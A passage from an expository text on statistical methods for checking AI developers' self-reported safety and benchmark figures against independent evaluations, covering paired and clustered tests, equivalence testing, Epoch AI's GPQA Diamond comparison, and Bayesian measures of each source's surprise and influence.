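Suppose the two parties in the invented example had instead run the same 600 prompts, with the developer finding 3 violations and the evaluator 12. Fisher's test, which wrongly treats the samples as separate, gives a p-value of 0.034. If the developer's three violations all occurred on prompts that also failed for the evaluator, the results disagree on nine prompts, all of which failed only for the evaluator, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.004. If no prompt failed for both, 3 failed only for the developer and 12 only for the evaluator, and McNemar's p-value is 0.035. A reader who has only the two totals can work out this range for the paired p-value, but the exact value requires the results for each prompt.

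Pairing is especially powerful when both parties test the same model, as in a check on a developer's figure. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise, the choice of questions (some are harder than others) and the model's answers (which can differ each time it sees the same question). If both parties give the model the same questions under the same conditions, the question noise cancels out of the gap and only the answer noise remains. Each party can reduce the answer noise by asking every question several times and averaging. The choice of questions still matters for estimating the rate in the wider pool, but a check for conflict doesn't need that rate.

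A model's answers can vary considerably between runs. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest in which Claude Opus 5 was given the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. Of the seven items that changed, four must have gone from rejected to not rejected and three the other way, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

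### When prompts come in clusters

Groups of related prompts make the gap between two figures look more significant than it is. Testers often write several paraphrases of one dangerous request, or ask several questions about one passage of text. If the model gives a harmful answer to one paraphrase, it will probably do so for others, so ten paraphrases provide less information than ten unrelated requests. The usual formula for the standard error treats the ten results as independent, which makes the standard error too small.

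Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much related questions increase the standard error on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the naive one of 0.44. It was 1.9 times the naive one on MGSM, which translates each of its mathematics questions into several languages, and only 1.1 times on the reading test RACE-H.

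If each scenario has $m$ prompts and the correlation between results within a scenario is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of roughly

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose both samples in the invented example consisted of scenarios with ten paraphrases each, and results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.3. The variance would be 3.7 times larger, and the z-score would shrink from −3.25 to −1.69. The p-value would rise from 0.001 to 0.09, so chance could plausibly explain the apparent conflict.

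The usual remedy is to treat the scenario, rather than the prompt, as the unit of analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. Each sample is made up of whole questions with all their paraphrases. When both parties use the same clustered prompts, the analyst applies both corrections by taking the difference between the two results on each prompt and then calculating a clustered standard error for those differences.

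### Epoch AI's check of self-reported scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, applied a test of this kind to developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, comparing them with scores from its own runs. GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It measures capability rather than the rate of harmful answers, but the problem of comparing a developer's number with an outsider's is the same. For each developer, the analysis covers the best-performing model released between 2023 and 2025 that Epoch AI had tested itself.

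For each model, Epoch AI subtracted its own score from the self-reported one and divided the gap by the standard error of its own score. It then calculated a p-value for the hypothesis that both scores came from the same distribution.

| Model | Self-reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch AI's standard error (points) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
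| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

None of the gaps is close to significant. Epoch AI concluded that most developers' scores align closely with its own, which suggests "that systematic over-estimation is rare".

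The data rule out large, general exaggeration. The average of the eight gaps, each weighted by the inverse of its squared standard error, is 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.5 if the published standard errors are accurate. The interval includes both zero and an average exaggeration of two points. One of the eight scores is not really self-reported, because Mistral had published no GPQA result for its model and Epoch AI used a third party's score that Mistral had endorsed. Without that score, the average gap is 1.1 points (−0.8 to 3.0), and six of the seven remaining gaps favour the developer. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight, so it is weak evidence of exaggeration at most.

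The evidence is weaker for individual models. If a developer had exaggerated its figure by 5 points and the standard error was 2.7 points, Epoch AI's test would have detected the exaggeration less than half the time.

The choice of models also affects what the comparison shows. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI's own 16 runs averaged 55% with a standard error of 3 points. The same z-test would give that gap a p-value of about 0.001. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings, though it could not determine which ones. The table omits this model because it was not the best Anthropic model available for the later comparison.

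### Testing for agreement

A p-value above 0.05 means that the data do not rule out equal rates, but they may not rule out very unequal ones either. With small enough samples, almost any two figures are "not significantly different", so the phrase doesn't mean that they agree. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that researchers often conclude from a nonsignificant result that there is no effect, and recommends equivalence testing, which is designed to support that conclusion.

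An equivalence test begins with a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Medicine has established margins for some measures. *Making 'null effects' informative* cites 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale for patients with back pain, because that is the point at which they say they feel slightly better rather than the same. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least as large as the margin, in either direction. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests separately against a gap at or above the margin and a gap at or below its negative. The figures count as equivalent only if both tests reject. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie entirely between the negative margin and the positive margin.

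With a margin of 5 points and Epoch AI's standard errors, GPT-5 passes narrowly, since its 90% interval runs from −2.4 to 4.8. Grok 4 and Qwen 3 also pass. The other five models fail. DeepSeek R1 is among them, even though its two scores differ by only 0.2 points, because its large standard error gives an interval from −5.5 to 5.1. For those five models, the test establishes neither conflict nor agreement.

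The result depends on the margin, and the choice of 5 points is a judgement. Analysts can test other margins to show how much the result changes, as *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) does with 3, 5 and 7 points. At 3 points, none of the eight models in Epoch AI's table would pass. At 7 points, six would, though Claude Opus 4.1 would only just pass. Analysts can also report the tightest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For Epoch AI's comparison, this margin ranges from 3.8 points for Grok 4 to 7.4 for Llama 4 Maverick.

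Two figures can also differ significantly and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models' scores on puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. For four models, McNemar's test detected a difference between the languages, but the differences were 4.8 points or less and all four models passed the equivalence test. The sample was large enough for McNemar's test to detect a real difference that was too small to matter by the researchers' standard.

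Agreement takes more data to establish than people tend to assume. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and none had declared a numerical margin in advance. Singh also calculates how many questions such a claim would need. For $n$ shared questions, a share $p_d$ on which the two runs disagree, a margin $m$ and 80% power,

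$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

on the optimistic assumption that the true gap is zero. In Singh's data on GPQA, compressed and original models typically disagreed on 4.8% of questions, so certifying agreement within 2 points takes about 750 questions. An analyst who ignored the pairing would need about 7,200. With the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and the same rate of disagreement, the formula gives a margin of 3.9 points as the best that one answer per question could support. Two testers with different prompts might well disagree more often.

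Even certified agreement between two figures covers only their totals. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model had accuracies within 0.6 points on 1,000 mathematics problems. But 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong between the two versions, and 8.5% went from wrong to right. Two safety figures could likewise match even if the underlying failures were different.

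### Which errors belong in Epoch AI's test

The verdicts on the eight models all depend on a standard error that is arguably the wrong one for this purpose. Epoch AI calculates it by Miller's method, which treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set. The standard error therefore includes noise from the choice of questions as well as the answer noise.

The published numbers confirm this. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. If it did so for GPT-5, whose average was 84.5%, the answer noise could be at most

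$$\sqrt{\frac{0.845 \times 0.155}{198 \times 16}} = 0.0064$$

or 0.64 points. Its reported standard error is 2.2 points, so most of that must come from the choice of questions.

The developers, however, used the same 198 questions. If those questions happened to suit GPT-5, they raised both OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's and left the gap unchanged. The test should therefore exclude the part of the standard error that comes from the choice of questions, because including it makes gaps look less significant than they are. The test should also include the answer noise in the developer's own score, because omitting it makes gaps look more significant than they are. Which effect is larger depends on how many times the developer ran the benchmark.

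Whether the gap for Llama 4 Maverick is significant may depend on how many times Meta ran the benchmark. Suppose Epoch AI ran it 16 times. If Meta also averaged 16 runs, the standard error of the gap would be at most 1.2 points, and the gap of 2.8 points would be significant, with a p-value of 0.02 or less. If Meta ran the benchmark once, the standard error could be as high as 3.4 points, and the gap would not be significant. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* says that testers usually average between 8 and 32 runs on GPQA Diamond, so the first case may be closer to the truth. Epoch AI's table does not give the developers' numbers of runs, and nobody can carry out the right test without them. For three of the other models (Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), Epoch AI's own standard error matches what a single run would produce, so it may have run those tests only once.

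A smaller standard error could turn some of the gaps into conflicts, but it would also let more models pass the equivalence test. Any such conflict might still be due to test setup, because the parties used different prompts and sampling settings. When Epoch AI varied these for OpenAI's gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI judged those differences not significant, given the small number of questions.

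GPQA Diamond has since become much less useful for such checks. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists an independent score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. A developer could exaggerate that score by at most 3.7 points, so repeating Epoch AI's analysis on the latest models would provide little evidence of how developers report results when they have more room to exaggerate.

### Fixed thresholds and repeated tests

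A simpler approach is to flag any gap above a fixed size, as *Evaluation Cards* (2026) does at 5% of a metric's range. This rule is easy to apply when reports give only scores, but it doesn't account for sample size or how rare the event is. In the invented example, 0.5% and 2.0% are 1.5 points apart, so a 5-point threshold would miss a fourfold difference with a p-value of 0.001. If each party uses 50 separate questions and scores are around 50%, the standard error of the gap is 10 points, so the same threshold would flag most pairs of figures by chance alone.

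Kübler and colleagues criticize an earlier study for treating accuracy losses of up to 2% as negligible. Using paired tests across several benchmarks, they could attribute a loss of 0.3% to a real change in the model. Whether a loss of that size matters is a separate judgment, which a threshold can express. An equivalence test also needs such a threshold, but it takes the uncertainty in the data into account as well.

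Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If eight developers all report honestly and an analyst tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.00625 to count as significant. Holm's method also keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

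In the invented example, the p-value from the log-odds is 0.0011. If this comparison were the most extreme of 40, Holm's method would multiply the p-value by 40 and get 0.046, which is slightly below the 0.05 threshold. Fisher's test gives 0.0013, which would become 0.052 and miss the threshold. A result that depends on the choice of test is a reason to collect more data. Analysts should choose the test and the set of comparisons before they see the figures.

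Claims of agreement need the same correction. Among the eight equivalence tests on Epoch AI's data, the smallest p-value is Grok 4's, at 0.012. This is above the corrected threshold of 0.00625, so none of the eight models passes with a margin of 5 points. Correcting also lowers statistical power, which is already low when violations are rare. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of testers. Five organisations that measure the same model form ten pairs, so with more than two sources, fitting one shared statistical model is usually better than testing every pair.

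## How does a shared model measure each source's influence and surprise?

Suppose a third party, evaluator B, joins the invented example with the rarer failures. It sends the model 500 prompts drawn at random from the same pool, with the same safeguards, grader and scoring rule, and finds 9 violations (1.8%). The developer still has 10 violations in 2,000 prompts, and evaluator A has 12 in 600. Testing each pair would show which figures differ, but it would not give an overall estimate of the rate or show how much that estimate depends on any one party.

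A shared model can give two numbers for each source, surprise and influence. Surprise measures how improbable the source's data are under a prediction made from all the other sources. Influence measures how much the pooled estimate and its uncertainty change when the analyst removes the source.

### One true rate, three sources

De Angelis and Presanis (2018), in *Analysing Multiple Epidemic Data Sources*, describe the general form of such a model. Their examples come from the 2009 influenza pandemic, where researchers estimated how often an infection led to hospital or death by combining blood samples, visits to doctors, hospital admissions and death records. No single source could have given the answer. If the sources' errors are independent, the posterior for the unknown quantity $\theta$ is proportional to the prior multiplied by every source's likelihood:

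$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta) \prod_s p(y_s \mid \theta)$$

In the simplest version, $\theta$ is the log-odds of a violation and all the sources measured the same $\theta$. Source $s$ reports log-odds $y_s$, with a normal error of variance $v_s$. A flat prior, which favours no value of $\theta$, drops out of the formula. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is then

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_s \frac{(y_s-\theta)^2}{v_s}$$

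Setting its slope to zero gives the pooled estimate $m$, and its curvature gives the variance $V$:

$$m = \frac{\sum_s y_s/v_s}{\sum_s 1/v_s}, \qquad V = \frac{1}{\sum_s 1/v_s}$$

The quantity $1/v_s$ is the source's precision, so the pooled estimate is an average weighted by precision.

| Source | Violations | Log-odds | Variance | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | 10 in 2,000 | −5.29 | 0.101 | 33% |
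| Evaluator A | 12 in 600 | −3.89 | 0.085 | 38% |
| Evaluator B | 9 in 500 | −4.00 | 0.113 | 29% |

The pooled log-odds are −4.38 with a standard error of 0.18. This corresponds to a rate of 1.24%, with a 95% interval from 0.87% to 1.76%.

The developer ran nearly two-thirds of the prompts but has only a third of the weight because it found only a third of the violations. Adding the counts, as in the first invented example, would give 31 in 3,100, or 1.00%. The two methods differ here because the normal approximation takes each variance from the source's own observed rate, and the developer's rate is much lower than the others. The methods nearly agree when the sources have similar rates, as with A and B, for which both give 1.91%.

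This strict model makes no allowance for between-source variance (spread beyond sampling error), so any source that doesn't fit will stand out.

### Surprise

To measure a source's surprise, the analyst first removes it and pools the rest, which gives an estimate $m_{\text{rest}}$ with variance $V_{\text{rest}}$. The surprise is the gap between the source's figure and that estimate, divided by the standard error of the gap:

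$$z_s = \frac{y_s - m_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{v_s + V_{\text{rest}}}}$$

The formula includes both variances because the source's figure and the prediction each have sampling error. The prediction leaves out the source because its own data would otherwise move the estimate towards its figure and make the gap look too small. *Outlier detection and influence diagnostics in network meta-analysis* (2019) uses the same idea to find unusual clinical trials, removing one trial at a time.

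For the developer, the other two sources give log-odds of −3.94 with a variance of 0.0485, so

$$z = \frac{-5.29 - (-3.94)}{\sqrt{0.1005 + 0.0485}} = -3.51$$

The result is 2.13 for evaluator A and 1.34 for evaluator B. The two-sided p-values are about 0.0004 for the developer, 0.03 for evaluator A and 0.18 for evaluator B. After Holm's correction for three tests, only the developer's p-value is below the 5% level.

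With just two sources, each is compared only with the other, so surprise is the z-score of the pairwise test, which is −3.25 for the developer and 3.25 for evaluator A. The measure can distinguish between sources only when there are at least three.

Surprise can also be expressed as a negative log predictive density, which is larger when the prediction gave less probability to values near the observed one:

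$$-\ln p(y_s \mid y_{\text{rest}}) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\left[2\pi(v_s + V_{\text{rest}})\right] + \frac{z_s^2}{2}$$

The values are 6.13 for the developer, 2.20 for A and 0.90 for B. They rank the sources in the same order as the z-scores because the first term is close to zero for all three. This form is useful in models whose errors aren't normal, where a z-score may be misleading.

A low probability is not suspicious in itself. As Laskey (2013) points out in *Conflict and Surprise*, any particular combination of many uncertain observations will be improbable, so an analyst has to compare it with the other combinations that could have occurred. The z-score does this by dividing the gap by its typical size.

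Laskey also shows that a model becomes doubtful only if some alternative makes the data much more probable. The odds that the model's assumptions have failed are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the data's probability under the alternative to its probability under the model. Suppose the alternative is that the developer's test has a source bias of unknown direction, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The developer's figure is about 77 times more probable under that alternative than under the shared model, so an observer who gave the bias a 5% chance beforehand should now give it about 80%. The same calculation for evaluator A raises 5% only to 12%.

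An older measure, which Laskey attributes to Jensen and colleagues, gives one number for the whole set of evidence. It is the base-2 logarithm of the product of the items' separate probabilities divided by their joint probability. A positive value means that the data fit better if the items are unrelated. The measure needs a proper prior rather than a flat one. With a normal prior on the log-odds, centred on −4 with a standard deviation of 1.5, it is about 4.7 for the invented example, so the three figures are about 25 times more probable if the sources measured unrelated rates than if they measured a single rate. A different prior would change that number. Laskey also gives an example in which a correct model produces a positive value 55% of the time, so only large values are informative. The measure doesn't identify which source is responsible for a conflict.

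### Influence

The most direct measure of influence is the change in the pooled estimate. With $w_s$ as the source's weight, the pooled estimate can be written as

$$m = w_s y_s + (1-w_s)m_{\text{rest}}$$

and subtracting $m_{\text{rest}}$ gives

$$m - m_{\text{rest}} = w_s(y_s - m_{\text{rest}})$$

The shift is therefore the source's weight multiplied by its discrepancy from the others. The developer's weight is 0.326 and its discrepancy is −1.36, so including it lowers the pooled log-odds by 0.44, which reduces the pooled rate from 1.91% to 1.24%. Cook's distance, a standard measure of influence in regression, also combines discrepancy and weight. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives it as a squared residual multiplied by a term that grows with the observation's weight.

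A source can also be influential by making the estimate more precise, even if it doesn't move it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence covers both effects by measuring how far the posterior with the source is from the posterior without it. To calculate it, an analyst draws values of $\theta$ from the posterior that includes the source. For each value, the analyst divides the density with the source by the density without it and takes the natural logarithm, then averages the logarithms to get the divergence. It is measured in nats and is zero if the two posteriors are identical.

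For this model, the divergence has a simple formula:

$$I_s = \frac{1}{2}\left[w_s z_s^2 - w_s - \ln(1-w_s)\right]$$

*Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Plummer, 2025) gives the same expression, apart from a factor of two, for deleting one observation from a linear model. The first term comes from the shift in the estimate, and the other two from the gain in precision. For the developer, the shift contributes 2.01 nats and the gain in precision contributes 0.03.

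| Source | Pooled rate without it | Surprise (z) | Shift in log-odds | Influence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | 1.91% | −3.51 | −0.44 | 2.04 |
| Evaluator A | 0.92% | 2.13 | +0.31 | 0.93 |
| Evaluator B | 1.06% | 1.34 | +0.15 | 0.29 |

The divergence depends on the direction of the comparison. Averaging over the posterior that excludes the developer would give 3.02 nats rather than 2.04. The ranking of the three sources stays the same, but anyone who reports a divergence should state its direction.

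*Bayesian inference for scale mixtures of skew-normal linear models* (2024) makes nats easier to interpret by comparing them with coins. The divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 80% of the time is 0.223 nats. By the same comparison, the developer's 2.04 nats correspond to a coin that lands heads 99.6% of the time, and B's 0.29 nats to one that lands heads 83% of the time. That paper and *A Bayesian Joint Modelling of Current Status and Current Count Data* (2024) both call an observation influential if its divergence exceeds 0.223 nats.

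That threshold is too low for three sources. If the shared model were exactly right, $z_s^2$ would average 1, and a source's influence would average $-\frac{1}{2}\ln(1-w_s)$. That is 0.20 nats for the developer, 0.24 for A and 0.17 for B. Even then, evaluator A would exceed the threshold on average, because it has more than a third of the weight. Dividing each source's influence by its expected value is more informative. The developer's influence is about ten times its expected value, A's nearly four times and B's 1.7 times. Plummer similarly detects outliers with the ratio of influence to leverage, which is how much an observation's position in the data lets it affect the fit.

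Influence and surprise are closely related. The divergence can also be written as

$$I_s = \mathrm{E}\left[\ln p(y_s \mid \theta)\right] - \ln p(y_s \mid y_{\text{rest}})$$

where the average is over the posterior that includes the source. Before the analyst adds the developer's figure, its negative log density is 6.13. Afterwards, averaged over the new posterior, it is 4.09. The difference of 2.04 is the developer's influence. Two-thirds of the original misfit therefore remains even after the estimate has moved towards the developer, which is another sign that one rate doesn't describe all three sources well.

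This relation also lets us estimate influence from a single fit, using samples from the full posterior. *Influential Observations in Bayesian Regression Tree Models* (2022) does this for models that would be slow to refit. Plummer analyses an even quicker approximation, half the variance of the source's log-likelihood across those samples. For the developer, it gives 1.38 nats instead of 2.04. The approximation works well when each observation has a small weight, but here every source has a weight of roughly a third, so refitting the model is better.

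### Removing groups of sources

Evaluator A's surprise of 2.13 is weak evidence that its figure is odd, because it is high mostly due to the developer's figure. The prediction for A combines the developer's figure with B's and gives the developer's 53% of the weight, which lowers the predicted rate to 0.92%, less than half of A's 2.0%. If the analyst predicts A from B alone, A's surprise falls to 0.24. The following table repeats this for each source.

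| Source removed | Remaining sources | Gap between them (z) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | A and B | 0.24 |
| Evaluator A | Developer and B | 2.80 |
| Evaluator B | Developer and A | 3.25 |

The disagreement disappears only when the developer's figure is removed. A, and to a lesser extent B, looks surprising because "the rest" includes that figure.

The developer's surprise of 3.51 does not show that its figure is wrong. If the analyst instead removes A and B together and predicts their combined result from the developer's figure, the surprise is the same size, because both calculations compare the same two groups of data. Two sources that agree are more persuasive than one only if they could have made different mistakes.

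Sources that share a fault can also make each other look less surprising. Suppose a contractor hired by the developer tests the model in the invented example on 2,000 new prompts and also finds 10 violations. The developer's surprise shrinks from −3.51 to −2.50, because the prediction now includes a similar figure. Evaluator A's grows from 2.13 to 2.90, making A the most surprising of the four sources. Statisticians call the first effect masking and the second swamping. Removing the developer and the contractor together solves the problem, since their combined surprise is −4.31.

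The influence formula works for groups as well as single sources. *Bayesian Tendon Breakage Localization under Model Uncertainty Using Distributed Fiber Optic Sensors* (2026) uses it to compare the effects of removing different subsets of sensor data. In the original three-source example, removing A and B together has an influence of 4.38 nats, more than twice the developer's. This is partly because the pair has two-thirds of the weight, so a large influence for a large group is not evidence of a fault.

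The choice of groups determines what an analyst can find. Plummer models hourly bicycle hire in Washington in 2011. When he groups the hours into days, most of the important outliers are around public holidays, and the day a hurricane arrived also stands out. When he examines hours individually, the most unusual is the one after midnight on 2 May, when people gathered in the city centre after the announcement of Osama bin Laden's death. For safety figures, natural groups include sources with the same funder, the same grader or the same set of prompts. The number of possible groups roughly doubles with each additional source, so testing many of them carries an especially high risk of false alarms.

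Plummer also describes a way to find groups of sources without refitting the model, by examining how their log-likelihoods vary together across samples from the posterior. In the invented example, A's and B's log-likelihoods have a correlation of almost 1, while the developer's has a correlation of about −0.9 with each of them. In a model with one unknown rate, these correlations show little more than which sources lie on the same side of the pooled estimate. They are more useful in larger models, where the groups may not be obvious.

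### Reading influence and surprise together

The two measures lead to different actions.

| | Low influence | High influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low surprise | No special check, but see whether the source had enough data to disagree | Verify the source's data, because the pooled estimate depends on them |
| High surprise | Look for a difference in method or an unusual finding; the pooled estimate is safe to use meanwhile | Compare test setups before relying on the pooled estimate, and report it with and without the source |

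The developer in the invented example has both high surprise and high influence. If it had promised not to release a model with a violation rate above 1.5%, the pooled estimate of 1.24% would permit release, but the 1.91% estimate that excludes the developer's result would not. A reader who saw only the pooled figure would not know that the decision depended on the developer's own test.

High influence with low surprise is easier to overlook. Suppose the developer had instead found 380 violations in 20,000 prompts, a rate of 1.9%. Its surprise would be almost zero, but its influence would be 1.00 nats, slightly more than A's in the original example. The 95% interval for the pooled rate would shrink from 1.25–2.9% to 1.7–2.1%, and the developer would have 95% of the weight. A and B would be too imprecise to reveal a small error in the developer's figure, so somebody should check the records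 behind it.

A well-known dataset on abalone, a shellfish, shows why such checks are worthwhile. Plummer predicts the weight of meat in 2,835 animals from their sex, size and total weight. Two animals have a very large influence because of their recorded heights, and one of them accounts for nearly half of the total influence. That animal is recorded with a height of 226 and a length of 91, and the other with a height of 3 and a length of 127. Plummer concludes that both heights are most likely data errors. A third animal is an outlier with little influence. Its measurements are ordinary, but it has the least meat relative to its total weight of any animal in the data.

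A small safety test, like that third animal, can be surprising but have little influence on the pooled estimate. Suppose a student group in the invented example found 3 violations in 50 prompts. At the pooled rate of 1.24%, the chance of finding at least 3 is only about 2%, yet adding the group's result would raise the pooled rate only to 1.42%. The result still deserves attention because the group may have found a kind of attack that the larger tests missed.

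More precision is not always an improvement either, and a source can have high influence without making the answer better. Xu (2025), in *Calibration-guided data fusion*, combined several kinds of laboratory data on how influenza spreads between cells and tested the method on 100 simulated datasets for each combination of sources. For some quantities, such as the duration of one phase of infection, a single experiment gave more reliable intervals than all the data together. In that case, adding a second experiment introduced an inconsistency.

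No cut-off separates high from low influence or surprise, and different methods can flag different sources. *Bayesian influence diagnostics and outlier detection for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy* (2019) compares several methods on one set of medical studies. One method flagged studies 7 and 15, another flagged 1, 7, 9 and 10, and a third flagged 1 and 15, so no study appeared on all three lists.

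In *Do decisions about outliers and influential effects matter?*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2026) tested whether four ways of handling extreme or influential estimates changed the conclusions of 358 meta-analyses from the behavioural sciences, each of which pooled at least ten estimates. They calculated each pooled result by two methods, one of them the precision-weighted mean used here. The treatment that changed results most removed every estimate that had moved the pooled result by more than a set number of standard errors. It typically changed the pooled effect by only 0.045, compared with a typical effect of 0.40. In 7.7% of cases, at least one of the four treatments changed whether the result was statistically significant, and nearly all of those results were already close to the threshold.

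Comparisons of safety figures will probably be more fragile than that. When Havranek and colleagues included meta-analyses with as few as five estimates, the share of changed verdicts rose to 13.5%. A comparison of safety figures may have only three sources. They recommend rereading a flagged study for mistakes and for differences in what it measured before removing it. Analysts should also decide in advance whether the main result will be the estimate with or without the flagged study, and publish both.

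### A worked case from medicine

*A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (Gu, Guo and Zhang, 2026) applies both ideas to a problem much like that of safety figures. An externally controlled trial compares treated patients with data from outside the trial, so its conclusion depends on whether the sources are compatible. The paper's example uses simulated data, modelled on a real type of submission to drug regulators, to examine whether Asian and non-Asian patients respond differently to a treatment that lowers a biomarker.

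The four sources are a global study of 100 patients (only 10 of them Asian), a regional study of 50 Asian patients, and published summaries of two groups of Asian patients, one of 60 and one of 40. With all four, the estimated difference in immediate response between the two populations is small and its interval includes zero, so the researchers conclude that the populations are comparable. They then refit the model without each source of Asian patients in turn, and once more without both published summaries.

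| Source removed | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.024 | −0.059 to 0.013 |
| Asian patients in the global study | −0.019 | −0.051 to 0.014 |
| Regional study | −0.016 | −0.056 to 0.022 |
| Publication 1 | −0.019 | −0.045 to 0.007 |
| Publication 2 | −0.043 | −0.081 to −0.008 |
| Both publications | −0.064 | −0.173 to −0.001 |

The conclusion depends on Publication 2, the smaller of the two published groups, because the interval excludes zero without it. Removing Publication 1 alone moves the estimate by +0.005 and removing Publication 2 alone moves it by −0.019, which suggests a combined effect of about −0.015, but removing both together moves it by −0.040.

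Gu and colleagues also compare each source's results with the fitted model's predictions. At every visit, the response is smaller than predicted in Publication 1 and larger than predicted in Publication 2. Gu and colleagues judge the sources compatible enough to combine, partly because these biases offset each other in the pooled estimate. That seems generous, because the sources still disagree, and the biases cancel only when the model includes both.

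Their checks differ from the surprise measure in two ways. The predictions come from a model that already includes the source being checked, which tends to hide its misfit. The p-values also seem to leave out the source's own sampling error, which exaggerates the misfit. For example, on the first day after treatment, the regional study's result is an unremarkable 0.92 standard errors from the prediction, but its p-value is 0.000. The formula for $z_s$ avoids both problems.

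A source can also affect the estimate and its precision differently. At twelve months, the regional study contributes the most precision, equivalent to about 51 patients, compared with about 28 for Publication 2, but removing it does not change the conclusion about the immediate response. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting influence on both the estimate and its precision. The Kullback-Leibler divergence combines the two, so it helps to report the shift in the estimate alongside it.

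After identifying an influential source, Gu and colleagues shift its data by increasing amounts until the conclusion changes. For Publication 2, the smallest downward shift they tried, 0.05, was enough to change the conclusion, while upward shifts of up to 0.20 did not change it. Applying the same test to the original invented example shows that the developer would have had to find 21 violations instead of 10 for its surprise to fall just within two standard errors. A proposed explanation for the gap, such as a lenient grader, would therefore have to account for roughly 11 missed violations.

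### Use on AI developers' figures

No published study appears to apply influence and surprise together to AI developers' figures. Related work uses similar data or terms for other purposes. *Evaluation Cards* labels each benchmark score as first-party, third-party or collaborative and shows whether more than one record reports it. This could help an analyst find results to pool, but it doesn't measure how much the pooled result depends on each party. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* includes a Bayesian regression on who reports what. It finds that developers give less detail than outside evaluators in six of seven categories of social impact, but it doesn't compare their results.

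Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that monitors an AI product while people use it. Their "surprise" is the difference between the product's predicted and observed behaviour, so it measures change in one system over time rather than disagreement between evaluators.

The calculations are simple enough to do in a spreadsheet, but suitable data are hard to find because the method needs at least three measurements of the same target quantity, each with a count or a standard error. Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA Diamond scores, for example, has only two sources per model.

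## How can conflict be located in a model with many sources and tests?

Epoch AI's comparison covers eight AI models, and testers often run the same models on several benchmarks. A hierarchical model can analyse all of these results together. It gives each group of results its own unknown rate and treats those rates as draws from a shared distribution, whose centre and spread the analyst also estimates.

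Suppose that source $s$ tests AI model $m$ on benchmark $b$, and that the true violation rate under its test setup is $p_{smb}$. A simple hierarchical model is

$$\ln\frac{p_{smb}}{1-p_{smb}} = \mu + a_m + d_b + g_s$$

where $\mu$ is an overall average, $a_m$ is higher for AI models that break the rules more often, $d_b$ is higher for benchmarks that provoke more violations, and $g_s$ is higher for sources that tend to find more of them. Each set of terms has its own normal distribution, and the variance of the $g_s$ terms is the between-source variance.

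With this structure, an analyst can check a developer's figure even if nobody else has run that AI model on that benchmark. The analyst predicts the figure from independent results for the same model on other benchmarks and for other models on the same benchmark. This prediction assumes that the effects are additive, which they may not be. In the Tau2-Bench tests described earlier, the same change of simulated customer raised one model's score much more than another's. A separate term for each combination of AI model and benchmark, or of AI model and source, would allow for this but would need much more data.

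When such a model fits badly, the cause may be a source, a benchmark, a prior or the assumption that the effects are additive. The methods below differ mainly in how well they distinguish these causes.

### HiBayES

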